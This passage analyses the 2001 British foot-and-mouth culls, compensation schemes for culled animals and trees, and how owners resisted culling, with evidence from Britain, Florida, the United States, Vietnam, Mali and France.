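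Neither the minister nor the modellers foresaw when the epidemic would peak. On 11 March Nick Brown, the agriculture minister, said he was "absolutely certain" that the disease was under control. The Lessons to be Learned Inquiry's *Foot and Mouth Disease 2001* (2002) judged that it was then out of control by any reasonable measure, and that his remarks helped to destroy farmers' trust. On 21 March Roy Anderson of Imperial College said on the BBC that the epidemic would not peak for many weeks, although new infections were probably at their highest that week.

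A cull that begins after the peak may still save many farms from infection. Vets had confirmed 644 infected farms by 26 March, less than a third of the eventual total. R, the average number of farms each infected farm infects, is about 1 at the peak, and the number of later infections depends heavily on how far below 1 it falls. The contiguous cull could therefore have prevented hundreds of infections even if it did not start the decline.

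It is hard to tell whether killing neighbouring herds stopped the epidemic, because so much else improved in the same fortnight. Crews were reaching infected farms much faster, the army had arrived to organise transport and disposal, and the number of vets was rising quickly. The government's chief scientific adviser told a parliamentary committee that the contiguous cull had helped to bring the disease under control. Cases fell much as the Imperial College team had predicted, and at first faster. But the prediction assumed that crews would meet both culling deadlines, and they missed them on about half of the farms, so the model had probably overestimated the spread. *Forecasting the 2001 Foot-and-Mouth Disease Epidemic in the UK*, a later modelling paper, finds that the epidemic's relative growth rate declined steadily over time, which would be unexpected if it had been growing exponentially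 until the cull cut it short.

Comparisons between regions give conflicting evidence. Mansley reports that officials did not carry out the contiguous cull in north Cumbria, which had about 700 infected farms. Half of the premises there kept their animals, yet cases rose and fell just as they did in the rest of Britain. This makes the contiguous cull harder to defend, but the comparison is imperfect because north Cumbria had the three-kilometre sheep cull instead. In Dumfries and Galloway, crews carried out both culls more fully, and the National Audit Office says this helped to confine the outbreak quickly. But the Lessons to be Learned Inquiry found that Scotland had planned better and acted faster from the first day, which might have been enough to confine the outbreak.

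In draft conclusions reported in The Independent's *Cull of 6.5m animals 'may not have affected' spread of foot-and-mouth*, a European Parliament committee called it "doubtful" that the contiguous cull had curbed the epidemic. The Lessons to be Learned Inquiry accepted that both culls had contributed to disease control. Judging by the dates, the contiguous cull did not stop the epidemic's growth, but its defenders have a better case when they say that it hastened the decline.

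### What a negative test means

Many farmers wanted to know whether their dead animals had been infected, but crews rarely took samples on neighbouring farms. The National Audit Office has results for only 5 per cent of these farms, and 30 per cent of those tested were positive. It warns that vets mostly tested animals that already looked ill, so the true share of infected farms was probably much lower. If every untested farm was clean, the share was about 1.5 per cent. That fits the low estimates Tildesley and colleagues cite for the precautionary culls in general.

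Testing in the three-kilometre cull found even less infection. Mansley reports that 2 of 115 flocks were positive, while he and his colleagues later counted only one. If those flocks were typical, two positives would imply about 35 infected farms among the 2,000, but the sample was so small that the number could be anywhere from 4 to 120. Wider blood testing after the epidemic also found few flocks that had ever had the virus. Undetected infection in sheep had spread the disease around the country in February, but by late March it was apparently no longer driving the epidemic.

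Low figures like these do not show that the contiguous cull was useless. Some infected herds and flocks tested negative because the animals were still incubating the virus, the sample had deteriorated on the way to the laboratory, or the vet had sampled only a few healthy sheep in an infected flock. More importantly, the modellers' 17 per cent was the chance that a neighbouring herd would catch the disease later if crews left it alone. A crew that arrived within two days would often kill the animals before they were infected, so a successful cull would produce mostly negative tests. Killing uninfected animals also leaves the virus fewer places to spread.

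A positive test in a culled herd is also weak evidence that the cull helped. If a vet on patrol would have spotted the disease the next day, killing the herd a day early prevented little spread.

Tests on the supposedly infected farms are more troubling for the government. Vets usually diagnosed the disease by eye to save time, and 22 per cent of the farms they confirmed this way and then sampled tested negative. At the Carlisle, Chelmsford and Leeds control centres, 90 to 95 per cent of the farms diagnosed as infected tested positive, but at Gloucester, Worcester, Stafford and Caernarfon only 30 to 50 per cent did. Some of the negatives were false, and in the Black Mountains of Wales vets sent no samples from the farms with the clearest signs. Still, some of the farms that tested negative were probably healthy, and under the contiguous cull each mistaken diagnosis meant that healthy herds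 next door were killed too.

### What later simulations found

Tildesley and colleagues simulated the 2001 epidemic without the contiguous cull. They started with the real farms and the real pattern of early infection and, as in their county simulations, counted every farm that lost its livestock.

| Policy simulated | Farms losing livestock | Length in days |
|---|---|---|
| No contiguous cull | 13,145 | 346 |
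| Contiguous cull of the lowest-risk neighbours | 11,405 | 234 |
| Contiguous cull of neighbours chosen at random | 10,413 | 208 |
| Contiguous cull of all neighbours | 9,223 | 195 |
| Cull of all farms within 0.8 km instead | 11,125 | 137 |
| No contiguous cull, but 24- and 48-hour targets met | 11,894 | 314 |
| Contiguous cull of all neighbours, targets met | 7,468 | 181 |
| The real epidemic | 10,598 | 220 |

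These averages suggest that the contiguous cull saved farms, even when crews chose the neighbours least likely to be infected. They also suggest that speed alone would have saved about 1,250 farms, fewer than the cull of neighbours did. But without a contiguous cull, 95 per cent of the simulated epidemics led to the loss of between 9,499 and 16,188 farms, so the real total of 10,598 could easily have occurred without one. The real epidemic was slightly shorter than nearly all of those simulations, which lasted between 229 and 529 days.

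Some of the vets' complaints about the Imperial College model do not apply here, because this model accounts for the numbers of cattle and sheep on each farm. Their main objection still applies, because the result depends on how infectious the virus still was in late March, after the movement ban, which the two camps dispute. When Tildesley and colleagues made the virus spread less readily in the model, the contiguous cull no longer saved farms and only added to the losses. The modellers estimated the transmission rate from the 2001 epidemic. But Tildesley, Deardon and colleagues (2008), in *Accuracy of models for the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic*, acknowledge that claims for such models usually rest on fairly coarse comparisons with the data, and a model can match the national total of cases for the wrong reasons.

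Neither side is neutral. Donaldson opposed the policy in 2001 and later helped write the attack on it. Matt Keeling and Mark Woolhouse, two of the four people who produced the 2009 simulations, had modelled or advised on the epidemic at the time.

Cattle farms and large farms were the most likely to catch the disease and pass it on, but the precautionary culls fell mainly on small sheep farms and on the sheep of mixed farms. Tildesley and colleagues estimate from their simulations that this poor targeting led to the loss of livestock on another 1,000 to 2,000 farms and prolonged the epidemic by up to a month. They do not blame the owners, but the National Audit Office reports that the fiercest opposition came from owners of prime cattle and from hobby farmers, and the April concession exempted many cattle. Those who fought hardest therefore included some of the owners whose herds were the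 most useful to cull, if the model is right. But if the vets are right, cattle were the safest animals to spare, because anyone could see when they fell ill.

### Vaccination as the alternative

The government could have vaccinated healthy animals instead of killing them. Under a "vaccinate-to-live" policy, farmers keep vaccinated animals for their normal working lives, whereas under "vaccinate-to-kill" the vaccine only slows the virus until crews can slaughter the herd.

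A vaccine takes several days to work, so officials have to vaccinate well beyond the known infections. In 2001 there was also no internationally accepted test for distinguishing vaccinated animals from infected ones. Vaccinated cattle and sheep exposed to the virus can carry it in their throats without falling ill, and cattle can do so for more than three years. Mansley notes that no experiment has shown a carrier cow infecting another, although some outbreaks suggest that it can happen. Importing countries therefore had a reason, or at least an excuse, to refuse animals and meat from a country that vaccinated.

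European law banned routine vaccination but allowed it in an emergency. In its 2001 outbreak, the Netherlands vaccinated animals and then slaughtered them, a policy known as vaccinate-to-kill, and ended the outbreak quickly. It slaughtered about 10,000 animals for each infected farm, compared with 2,000 in Britain, and the British ministry cited this as a reason not to copy the Dutch. The comparison is misleading because the Dutch outbreak was far smaller, and wide culls destroy the most hosts per infected site in small outbreaks, as in Florida.

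Britain came close to vaccinating cattle and letting them live. Donaldson says the scientific advisers unanimously supported vaccinating 200,000 cattle in Cumbria before the animals left their winter sheds for pastures that might be contaminated. The ministry obtained European permission and put teams on standby. But the farmers' unions worried about exports, and food companies doubted that shoppers would buy meat and milk from vaccinated cattle, although the Food Standards Agency saw no risk to health. The milk would have had to be pasteurised and the meat deboned. On 26 April, when cases were already falling steeply, the ministry announced that it would not vaccinate without the support of a substantial majority of farmers, vets, the food industry and consumers.

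In 2001, organised farmers blocked vaccination, which would have kept healthy animals alive. The National Farmers' Union accepted the need for both culls, though some farmers refused to let the slaughtermen in.

Opinion moved towards vaccination after the epidemic. The Royal Society recommended preparing for emergency vaccination, though a minister stressed in a parliamentary reply (Hansard, 2002) that some culling would still be necessary. Tildesley and colleagues report that carefully targeted vaccination, combined with culling of infected farms and their known contacts, would minimise losses in a future British epidemic. They found that adding a contiguous cull would usually make matters worse by killing animals the vaccine had already protected.

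In 2002 WOAH also cut the time that a country must normally wait to regain disease-free status, from twelve months to six, if it lets its vaccinated animals live. A European directive of 2003 gave governments more freedom to choose this policy, and laboratories developed tests that can distinguish infection from vaccination. But a country that kills its vaccinated animals can regain its status after only three months, so exporters still have a reason to prefer slaughter. When foot-and-mouth reached Hungary and Slovakia in March 2025, both governments vaccinated herds to slow the virus and then killed the vaccinated animals.

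## What owners lose, what they are paid and when they comply

British farmers who lost livestock to the culls of 2001 received the market value of their animals, about £125,000 on average. Florida homeowners received a $100 gift card for the first tree they lost. Whether such payments persuade owners to cooperate depends on what the host is worth to them and on what would happen to them and the host if they refused.

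### A rule for the owner's choice

Suppose officials offer an owner a payment C for a healthy host, and she gets nothing if she refuses. The host is worth V to her, which may be more than its market price. If she keeps it, there is a chance q that she will lose it to the disease anyway. She also runs a chance p of a penalty of size F. On average, refusing leaves her with (1 − q)V − pF, so she does better to refuse when

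(1 − q)V − pF > C.

Suppose a tree is worth $300 to its owner and has a 10% chance of dying from the disease, and one refuser in ten has to pay a $500 fine. Then V is $300, q is 0.1 and pF is $50. Refusing is worth $270 − $50 = $220, so the owner refuses if the state offers $100. To change her mind, the state would have to offer more than $220, raise the expected penalty from $50 to more than $170, or convince her that the tree had more than a 50% chance of dying.

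The rule assumes that an owner can prevent the destruction by refusing. If a crew comes back with a warrant a month later and pays her then, she risks only the fine by refusing, and the payment gives her no reason to cooperate sooner. The rule also leaves out any wish to help the neighbours and any anger at being ordered about.

The chance q differs greatly between diseases. For a Florida homeowner it was close to zero, since canker seldom kills the tree. For a flock infected with bird flu it is high, since most of the birds die. The Federal Register notice of a new American rule, *Payment of Indemnity and Compensation for Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza* (2024), says that infected birds would have "at most, minimal salvage value" because most would have died anyway. A farmer with an infected flock therefore gains from almost any payment. A neighbour with healthy birds has more to lose,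 and so does an owner who thinks the danger has passed. The owners of a Canadian ostrich farm, for example, fought a cull order in 2025, believing their surviving birds were immune.

### What governments have paid

Florida gave homeowners a $100 Walmart gift card for the first tree and $55 in cash for each additional one, according to WGCU's *State May Pay Millions To Homeowners For Lost Citrus Trees*. Thousands complained that their trees were worth more, and some later won larger sums in court. *Citrus industry felt the squeeze* (Christensen, 2006) reports that commercial growers received up to $9,000 an acre and also said it did not cover their losses. The two groups may have received similar amounts per tree, since $9,000 for an acre of 130 trees is about $70 a tree, and a homeowner with three trees got $210, also $70 a tree.

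If so, the industry probably backed the programme because it stood to gain from eradication, not because it was better paid than the homeowners who sued. The growers' support broke up in the winter of 2005–06, when federal officials told them that up to 220,000 more acres would have to burn, and then that the government could no longer promise compensation. Because the two announcements came so close together, nobody can say how much losing the promise of compensation mattered.

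British law entitled farmers to the value of any animals the state killed for disease control. The agriculture ministry took this to mean market value and excluded lost future income. The National Audit Office puts total compensation at £1,158 million for 4.2 million animals. Payments to individual farmers ranged from £20 to more than £4 million.

With the markets closed, valuers had no current prices to work from, and their valuations rose. Cattle averaged about £500 a head in the first four weeks and about £1,500 at the peak in May, while sheep rose from £100 to £300 by July. Valuers also set higher values because they expected a shortage of stock after the epidemic. The ministry let farmers choose their own valuer from a local list, hoping they would then cooperate with early slaughter, and the valuers' professional body complained that farmers could shop around for the most generous one.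 Valuers earned 1 per cent of the value they set, though the ministry capped the fee at £1,500 a day.

On 22 March 2001 the ministry tried to speed things up by offering fixed rates to any farmer who would do without a valuation. It set the rates within the top quarter of pre-epidemic prices and expected at least 70 per cent of farmers to accept, but only 4 per cent did. The rates became a minimum, because a farmer could take them for his poorer animals and have the better ones valued separately. They also upset farmers who had already been paid less for their stock and wanted the rates backdated. By April 2002 the ministry had received 1,430 complaints and disputes about valuations, many from farmers who had compared their payments with their neighbours'. Rising valuations may also have given farmers a reason to put off slaughter for a few weeks in the hope of a better price.

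The United States pays for poultry from a published table. USDA's *Veterinary Services Indemnity Table for 2026* (2026) gives these rates, in force since 1 July 2026:

| Bird | Value per head |
|---|---|
| Commercial laying hen, 18–45 weeks | $16.44 |
| Commercial laying hen, 46–65 weeks | $8.22 |
| Commercial laying hen past 86 weeks, not moulted for a second laying cycle | $0.01 |
| Broiler chicken, 32–41 days | $3.90 |
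| Male turkey, 12 weeks or older | $34.88 |
| Adult hen in a flock of 500 birds or fewer | $24.08 |
| Adult show hen in such a flock | $49.18 |

The laying-hen rates fall with age because an older hen has fewer eggs left to lay. A company with 100,000 hens would be due $1.64 million if the birds had just started laying and $1,000 if they were at the end of their laying lives. The small-flock rate does not fall with age, so the keeper of a few old hens gets far more per bird than a company would for hens of the same age. Other regulations can reduce the payment below the figure in the table.

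### Losses that payment misses

The host is often worth more than its market value to the people who resist. Piedra, Moskovitz and Nitze (2006) interviewed Florida homeowners for the *Miami Herald* in January 2006, after the state had stopped the felling. Their article, *Too little, too late for treeless citrus lovers*, describes people who missed the shade, the smell and the morning juice. Chris Tyson of Coral Gables used to pick her breakfast from her 15 trees. She said that inspectors had declared them all free of canker, and that she came home one day to find them cut down. At the state's rates, the compensation for 15 trees was $870. Jack Haire, a retired man who had joined the lawsuit against the programme, wanted officials "off my property, out of my life", which a higher payment per tree would not have achieved.

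Breeding animals raise a similar problem on farms. Compensation for a pedigree herd covers the animals' auction price, but the owner may not find others of the same bloodline for sale. In Britain few valuers knew enough about pedigree stock to price it. The highest valuations were £50,000 for a Swaledale ram and £48,000 for a Limousin bull, and the ministry could not always find evidence of bloodlines or past sales to support such figures. By mid-2002 it had questioned more than 150 valuers without reducing a single valuation. Officials will therefore often be unable to tell whether a payment scheme has undervalued a rare animal or overvalued an ordinary one.

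Lost trade is larger and easier to measure, but governments usually leave it out of compensation. APHIS, the US Department of Agriculture's inspection service, runs the compensation scheme for poultry. Its guidance to farmers acknowledges that bird flu costs them far more than the destroyed flock and the cleaning, and that the law limits what APHIS can pay.

Some of the largest losses fall on people whose animals survive, or who have none. In 2001, movement restrictions stopped about 130,000 British farms from selling healthy livestock, and European rules barred the government from compensating them. The National Audit Office notes that these farmers could be worse off than those who had lost their herds, because they kept buying feed without any extra income. The restrictions lowered V in the rule, since a herd that its owner can't sell, move or graze may be worth less to him alive than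 the state will pay for it dead. Tourism and its suppliers lost between £4.5 billion and £5.4 billion in revenue, several times what the government paid farmers. Hotel owners had no herd to withhold and received nothing from the compensation for slaughter. The government offered small businesses mainly deferred taxes, loans and grants.

### Payment and reporting

Officials can cull around an outbreak only if someone reports it. An owner whose birds start dying can report them, treat them, bury them or sell them before anyone notices. The owner therefore compares the official payment with what a sick chicken would sell for.

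*The Perceived Value of Passive Animal Health Surveillance* (Delabouglise, Antoine‐Moussiaux and colleagues, 2015) examines this choice using group discussions and interviews with 80 poultry farmers in three Vietnamese provinces in 2012 and 2013. Twelve groups divided 100 points among the things they might do if a disease killed more than half a flock within five days. Eleven groups gave no points to telling the veterinary authorities, and the twelfth gave eight. The groups preferred to ask a feed seller or veterinary shop for help, warn other farmers or sell quickly. In one province, farmers said they could sell sick broilers for 33 to 83 per cent of the market price. In another, python and crocodile farms bought sick and dead birds for 10 to 20 per cent.

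Vietnam pays for culled flocks, perhaps at close to the market price. But farmers reported waiting from several months to more than a year for the money, while many had to repay feed sellers within two to four months. They also feared that news of an outbreak would lower prices for everyone nearby. Researchers asked some of them how likely they would be to report an outbreak under different payments and conditions, and used the answers to estimate the dollar value of these concerns. Six farmers valued the delay, fees and paperwork at a median of $694, and five valued the harm to other producers at a median of $442. Four valued official help with controlling the disease, such as disinfecting the farm, at $292.

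These figures show why even full compensation can fail. The study implies a price of about $4 a chicken, so a flock of 300 would be worth $1,200 healthy and between $400 and $1,000 if the farmer sold it sick. If the government promised him the full $1,200, the promise would be worth about $500 to him after he allowed for delay and paperwork. If he also minded the harm to his neighbours, it would be worth about $60. Official help would raise that to about $350, which is still less than the $400 he could get for the sick birds at the lowest price. The example combines medians from different farmers, and only 11 of the 17 interviews in that province gave usable answers, all about imaginary outbreaks. Still, the worries that farmers mentioned only late in an interview mattered about as much to them, in money terms, as the sums they talked about first.

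In *Poultry farmer response to disease outbreaks in smallholder farming systems* (2020), Delabouglise, Nguyen and colleagues sent monthly questionnaires to 53 small farms in southern Vietnam from June 2015 to January 2017. Farmers sold or slaughtered about 17 per cent of their small flocks (16 birds or fewer) in a month without an outbreak. This rose to 28 per cent when chickens on the farm were dying of disease, and to 56 per cent when they were dying suddenly, as they do from bird flu. Traders took a larger share of these birds than usual, which could spread infection to markets and other farms. The figure for sudden deaths rests on only 11 monthly observations of small flocks, and the researchers found no clear effect in larger flocks. They did not test whether faster or higher payment would have changed what farmers did.

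Reporting is also rare in other countries with many backyard flocks. For *Deficient Reporting in Avian Influenza Surveillance, Mali* (2012), Molia, Kamissoko and colleagues visited households in 32 randomly chosen villages six times between November 2009 and February 2011. They recorded 86 cases in which a household's birds had shown signs suggesting bird flu, of which owners had reported 15 (17 per cent). Some of these birds probably had Newcastle disease, which looks similar, but owners were supposed to report that too. In a Nigerian survey that Molia and colleagues cite, 56.5 per cent of respondents said they would not report suspected bird flu to officials.

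Surveys in Asia found even less reporting. In *Knowledge, attitudes and practices related to avian influenza among poultry workers*, a study from Nepal, 4 per cent of respondents said they had notified the authorities of sick or dead birds. In *Avian Influenza Risk Perceptions, Laos*, none of the households that described what they did with dead poultry had reported the deaths, and most had buried the birds. In *Knowledge and Perceptions of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza (HPAI) among Poultry Traders*, most of the 408 market traders would not report suspicious deaths, and in Bali the share was 74 per cent.

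There is some evidence that poor compensation discourages owners from reporting disease, but a compensation policy alone is not enough to make them report. Kanamori and Jimba (2007), in *Compensation for Avian Influenza Cleanup*, report that Nigerian farmers were still owed more than 50 million naira (over $400,000) for culled birds because the ministry had cash-flow problems. Molia and colleagues list mistrust of government payment schemes among the main obstacles to reporting, along with fatalism about animal disease and not knowing whom to tell. Compensation also can't influence owners who don't think there is anything to report. A Cambodian villager quoted in *Role of regulatory capacity in the animal and human health systems* described a "season of chicken dying" in which almost every household lost its birds and nobody told the village vet. The same study found that, of the three Mekong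 countries it covered, only Vietnam had a formal policy of paying for culled flocks, yet Vietnamese farmers seldom reported.

Farmers in richer countries also say that payment matters. In *Norwegian farmers' vigilance in reporting sheep showing scrapie-associated signs*, a survey about a fatal brain disease, 71 per cent said government compensation was very important to whether they would report sheep with signs of the disease. Farmers who cared strongly that reporting would help to eradicate the disease were also more likely to say they would report. These answers are only stated intentions, but they suggest that an owner's opinion of the campaign matters as well as the money.

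### When payment is too generous

A farmer who knows that the state will pay for his flock has less reason to protect it. Suppose an outbreak would cost him $1 million, and that spending $50,000 on netting, disinfectant and staff training would cut his chance of having one by ten percentage points. If he bears the whole loss, the precautions save him $100,000 on average, so he buys them. If the state covers 80 per cent of the loss, they save him only $20,000, so he doesn't buy them, although they would save him and the state together twice what they cost.

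American officials have worried for a decade about paying farms that do too little to keep disease out. In the bird flu outbreak of 2014–15, APHIS at first paid in full even if a farm had no plan to keep the virus out. From 2016 it required larger farms to state that they had a plan and were following it, and from 2018 it required an audit of the paperwork every two years. By November 2024 the next outbreak had cost more than $1.4 billion, most of it in payments to owners. About $227 million had gone to farms infected more than once. These included 67 commercial sites, 19 of which had been infected at least three times.

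Since 31 December 2024, a commercial farm that has had bird flu can be paid for a later infection in the same outbreak only if it passes an inspection, normally in person, before it restocks, and another by video every six months. Farms just outside an infected zone must also pass an audit before bringing in new birds. The rule exempts smaller producers, such as egg farms with fewer than 75,000 hens, but exempt producers raise under 3 per cent of American turkeys and under 1 per cent of broilers.

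The repeat infections do not prove that payment made farmers careless. According to the notice in the Federal Register, even a farm with perfect precautions can catch the virus again, and the greatest risk factor it reports for egg farms is being close to an existing outbreak. Its best evidence for inspections is that previously infected farms that volunteered for an audit had no new infection in the following 180 days. But farmers who volunteer are probably already more careful than the rest. The new condition could also discourage farmers from reporting sick flocks, because those who expect to fail the audit expect no payment. On a large American farm this may not matter much, because thousands of dead hens are hard to hide and officials regularly test flocks near an outbreak.

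Britain has clearer evidence of payment changing behaviour for the worse. In March 2001 the government began paying for the welfare slaughter of healthy animals stranded by the movement ban. Farmers generally thought the payments, at up to 90 per cent of the generous fixed rates, were higher than open-market prices would have been. They registered more than a million animals within two weeks. In early April officials at a Cabinet Office meeting noted that the payments were giving farmers an incentive to let their livestock become welfare problems. Claims for animals in little or no distress held up the urgent ones. Some suffering animals died before anyone collected them, and their owners got nothing for them. Demand fell after the government cut the rates and relaxed the movement ban.

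A single payment thus has to be high enough to make an owner report disease but low enough to keep him careful, and these aims conflict. *An Assessment of the Economic Impacts of the 2019 African Swine Fever*, which found Vietnam's compensation for pig farmers slow and inconsistent, describes a proposal by Gramig and colleagues to separate the two aims by using payments to reward precautions and fines to punish failure to report. That is sensible where officials have a good chance of catching a farmer who doesn't report. In a Malian village, where owners reported about one suspicious case in six, the chance p of catching him is probably so small that a fine would have to be absurdly large to have any effect.

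### What money can buy

The studies support faster and more certain payment more strongly than higher payment. Vietnamese farmers were comparing cash today with compensation that might take a year to arrive. Paying sooner would remove much of that disadvantage without making infected animals more profitable than healthy ones. *Bringing together emerging and endemic zoonoses surveillance* points out that this requires records of who owned which animals before the outbreak and money already set aside, and poorer countries may have neither. None of the studies raised payments in some places but not others and compared the number of reports, so the size of the effect on reporting is unknown.

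In 2001, Britain's agriculture ministry offered farmers prices in the top quarter of the market range to speed up the cull, but nearly all of them refused and had a valuer price their animals instead.

Some owners in Florida did not need to be paid to support the programme. Sidney Tough of Hialeah lost 54 trees, for which the state's rates came to $3,015. He was upset, but he told the *Herald* that he disagreed with the decision to stop funding the programme, because "you've got to get rid of it". Others might have agreed for a few hundred dollars. The owners who value their trees most are the hardest to win over. Suppose five neighbours each have one tree, which they value at $80, $150, $250, $400 and $1,000, and face the same risks as the owner in the first example. A payment of $100 wins over two of them, $220 wins over three and $350 wins over four, but the fifth holds out for more than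 $850. If the state must pay everyone the same amount, including her raises the total from $1,400 to over $4,250. If it pays her more than the others, they will soon want their own valuations, as British farmers did.

When officials are trying to eliminate hidden infection, destroying four out of five trees is not enough, and they will have to persuade or overrule the owners who refuse.

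## How owners refuse, hide and protest

British owners challenged 584 decisions to slaughter their animals in 2001. According to a written answer in Hansard (2002), 534 of these challenges concerned the contiguous cull, and the owners won 336 of those. Only four of the 584 reached a court. In the rest, the farmer argued that his animals were healthy, and the local head of the state veterinary service decided whether he was right. Larger protests, such as road blockades and protest camps, are much rarer, but they can force a government to reconsider a whole policy.

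### Refusing entry

A refusal delays the campaign. If an owner kept refusing in 2001, the ministry could ask the High Court for an injunction. It did so four times and failed twice, according to an earlier answer in Hansard (2001). Hundreds of local disputes probably delayed the cull more than the court cases did, because each one occupied a senior vet while time ran out on the 48-hour target for neighbouring farms.

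Ministers later said this had done real harm. In May 2002 the government told the House of Lords that disputes over whether particular animals had been exposed had made the contiguous cull less effective in some cases, as Hansard records. FWi's *Battle brews over Animal Health Bill* quotes a minister, Elliot Morley, as saying that vets in Thirsk, Yorkshire, blamed appeals and delays for their failure to bring the disease under control. The government made both statements while asking Parliament for wider slaughter powers, so it had a motive to stress the damage.

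In the simulations by Tildesley and colleagues, meeting the slaughter targets saved about 1,750 farms. Refusals can explain only part of that difference, because crews were also late on farms where nobody objected.

Officials upheld 63 per cent of the appeals against contiguous culls. If they did so because the animals were at little risk, the appeals corrected mistakes and saved healthy herds with almost no harm to disease control. Officials had certainly made some mistakes. FWi's *Contiguous culling discord* (2001) reports a complaint from Dick Sibley, president of the British Cattle Veterinary Association, that the ministry defined neighbouring farms in Devon to suit itself and that crews there were culling about three neighbouring farms for every confirmed case. But some officials may have upheld appeals because they were short of staff. One owner persuaded a court to stop a contiguous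 cull, and his farm later became infected.

### Hiding animals

Owners who hide or move their animals are a greater threat to eradication than owners who appeal. When an owner appeals, officials know where the animals are and can quarantine and inspect the farm until the danger has passed.

Keeping inspectors out can have much the same effect. Speakers at a Foundation for Science and Technology (2002) meeting on foot-and-mouth discussed a farmer with seven holdings who had resisted official inspection. All seven became infected. The speakers disagreed about how much farmers had spread the virus by driving between their fields, and one case is not enough to settle the question. But if this farmer did carry the virus from one holding to the next, an early inspection might have saved some of the other six. Selling the animals is worse, because the buyer may take the infection to a place where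 nobody is looking for it. The Vietnamese farmers who sold sick chickens to traders did this, though to recover some money rather than to defy a cull.

An owner who hides his animals cannot appeal, talk to a newspaper or ask other farmers to stand at his gate, and any neighbour can report him. Owners must therefore choose, to some extent, between hiding and protesting. A government that makes open refusal hopeless may drive some owners to hide their animals instead, which would be worse.

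### Waiting out the infection

The National Farmers' Union accepted the contiguous cull nationally, but its south-west branch helped farmers resist it. The aim was to hold out for about 21 days, by which time any hidden infection should have become apparent.

Waiting gives hidden infection time to show. Suppose that one neighbouring farm in ten has hidden infection, and that infected cattle show signs within three weeks 95 per cent of the time. After three weeks with no signs, the chance that a cattle farm is infected drops from 10 per cent to about half a per cent. If a farmer or vet would notice the signs in sheep only half the time, the chance for a sheep farm drops only to about 5 per cent. So waiting made good sense for cattle but much less for sheep.

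The risk falls on other farms, because a farm that fails this test has already been giving off virus for some days. After the three weeks, however, killing a healthy herd achieves little. An owner who delays long enough can therefore win the argument even if the original order was sensible.

The union claimed that almost none of about 150 farms that had held out in this way proved to be infected. On the modellers' estimate of a 17 per cent risk, about 25 should have caught the disease. If the union's claim is right, it looks like strong evidence against the cull.

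But the union made the count itself, and the farms were not a fair sample. Farmers had most reason to fight if they thought their animals were safe, either because they were kept in a shed or because a wood or main road separated them from the infected farm. Farmers whose cattle had been nose to nose with a neighbour's sick ones were more likely to expect infection and take the compensation.

A made-up example shows how much it can matter which farms refuse culling. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 neighbouring farms have a 50 per cent chance of catching the disease and the other 700 have a 3 per cent chance, so the average risk is 17 per cent. If 150 farms chosen at random refuse, about 26 of them will become infected. If all 150 come from the low-risk group, only four or five will, and a model that applied the correct average to them would predict far too many infections.

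We would expect the union's figure to be low for other reasons too. FWi reports that resistance in the south-west was growing in April, when the epidemic was already declining and every farm's risk had fallen. Farmers trying to save their herds probably also took more care over disinfectant and visitors. The figure therefore can't show that the cull was useless, but it does suggest that farmers and their vets could identify many of the farms that were safe to leave alone, as critics of the automatic cull had been saying.

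### Gathering supporters

Farmers are more likely to join other owners' resistance if they think officials are incompetent as well as harsh. By 11 March 2001 more than 40,000 carcasses lay rotting in Cumbria, according to the Lessons to be Learned Inquiry. John Burns, a farming journalist in the south-west, told FWi that ordinary producers could not see the point of killing healthy stock while the authorities left infected carcasses on farms for up to a week. FWi's *Virus fight inadequate, inquiry told* reports that David Hill, chairman of the union in Devon, later called the contiguous cull "computerised carnage" in his evidence. But David Richardson, who farmed near Jedburgh in Scotland and lost 1,800 sheep and 300 cattle, thought the cull had halted the disease in his area.

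French cattle farmers organised on a larger scale in the winter of 2025–26. Lumpy skin disease, a viral infection of cattle spread by biting insects, had reached France in June 2025. The government's policy was to kill the whole herd if one animal had the disease, and to vaccinate cattle in a wide zone around it. Two farmers' unions that usually disagree, the right-wing Coordination Rurale and the left-wing Confédération Paysanne, wanted vets to kill only the sick animals and vaccinate far more widely. The largest union, the FNSEA, supported whole-herd slaughter.

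In December 2025, farmers blocked the approach to a farm in Ariège, near the Pyrenees, to protect a herd of about 200 cattle. Police dispersed them with tear gas and vets killed the herd. Protesters then blockaded roads across the south-west. In response, the government extended vaccination to the whole region but refused to give up whole-herd slaughter.

The vaccination was a large practical concession. Vets had about three weeks to carry it out, compared with three months for the booster campaign a year later (Ducasse, *DNC : « Trois mois pour vacciner contre trois semaines l'an dernier »*, 2026). The state is also paying for boosters in the Pyrénées-Atlantiques until the end of 2026, and they are compulsory in part of the area (Ducasse, *Une campagne vaccinale cruciale pour l'avenir*, 2026). Farmers won much less on slaughter. Officials rehearsed their response on a farm in central France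 in November 2026, and a case could still lead them to kill all or part of a herd (Sweet FM, *Dermatose nodulaire : en Sologne, les éleveurs se préparent au pire*, 2026).

France had no new outbreak between January and October 2026, according to *La D.N.C., un an après* (Personeni, 2026). Both sides can claim credit, because the government slaughtered thousands of cattle and vaccinated millions. Winter may also have helped by reducing the number of biting insects. Either way, the protests did not prevent the state from containing the disease. Switzerland, which vaccinated several thousand cattle near the French and Italian outbreaks, has had no confirmed cases, according to *Dermatose bovine : fin de la vaccination, vigilance maintenue en Suisse* (La Télé, 2026).

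The effects on farmers have outlasted the outbreaks. Personeni describes breeders in the Doubs, in eastern France, who kept their animals away from the 2026 agricultural show because they were still distressed or did not trust others to follow the biosecurity rules.

### Phoenix the calf

In April 2001 a slaughter crew killed Philip and Michaela Board's 15 cattle in Membury, Devon, because a neighbouring farm was infected. The crew missed a newborn white calf, who spent five days beside her dead mother before being found alive on 23 April, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cute Calf Helps Limit Livestock Slaughter*. The family named her Phoenix. Ministry officials twice tried to enter the farm to kill her, according to BBC News' *Phoenix is 'ray of light' for future* (2001), but the Boards refused to let them in.

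On Wednesday her photograph was on the front pages of The Times and The Daily Telegraph, and protesters were telephoning the prime minister's office. Downing Street announced the same day that it would relax the contiguous cull. On Thursday the agriculture minister, Nick Brown, told the House of Commons that local vets could now spare cattle on neighbouring farms if biosecurity was adequate, though crews would still kill the sheep and pigs.

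Tim Yeo, the opposition's agriculture spokesman, pointed out that earlier that week ministers had defended the cull as necessary. He said the policy had changed when the prime minister's spin doctors saw the pictures. Brown replied that he had acted on scientific advice, according to BBC News' *Calf's plight 'did not change policy'* (2001).

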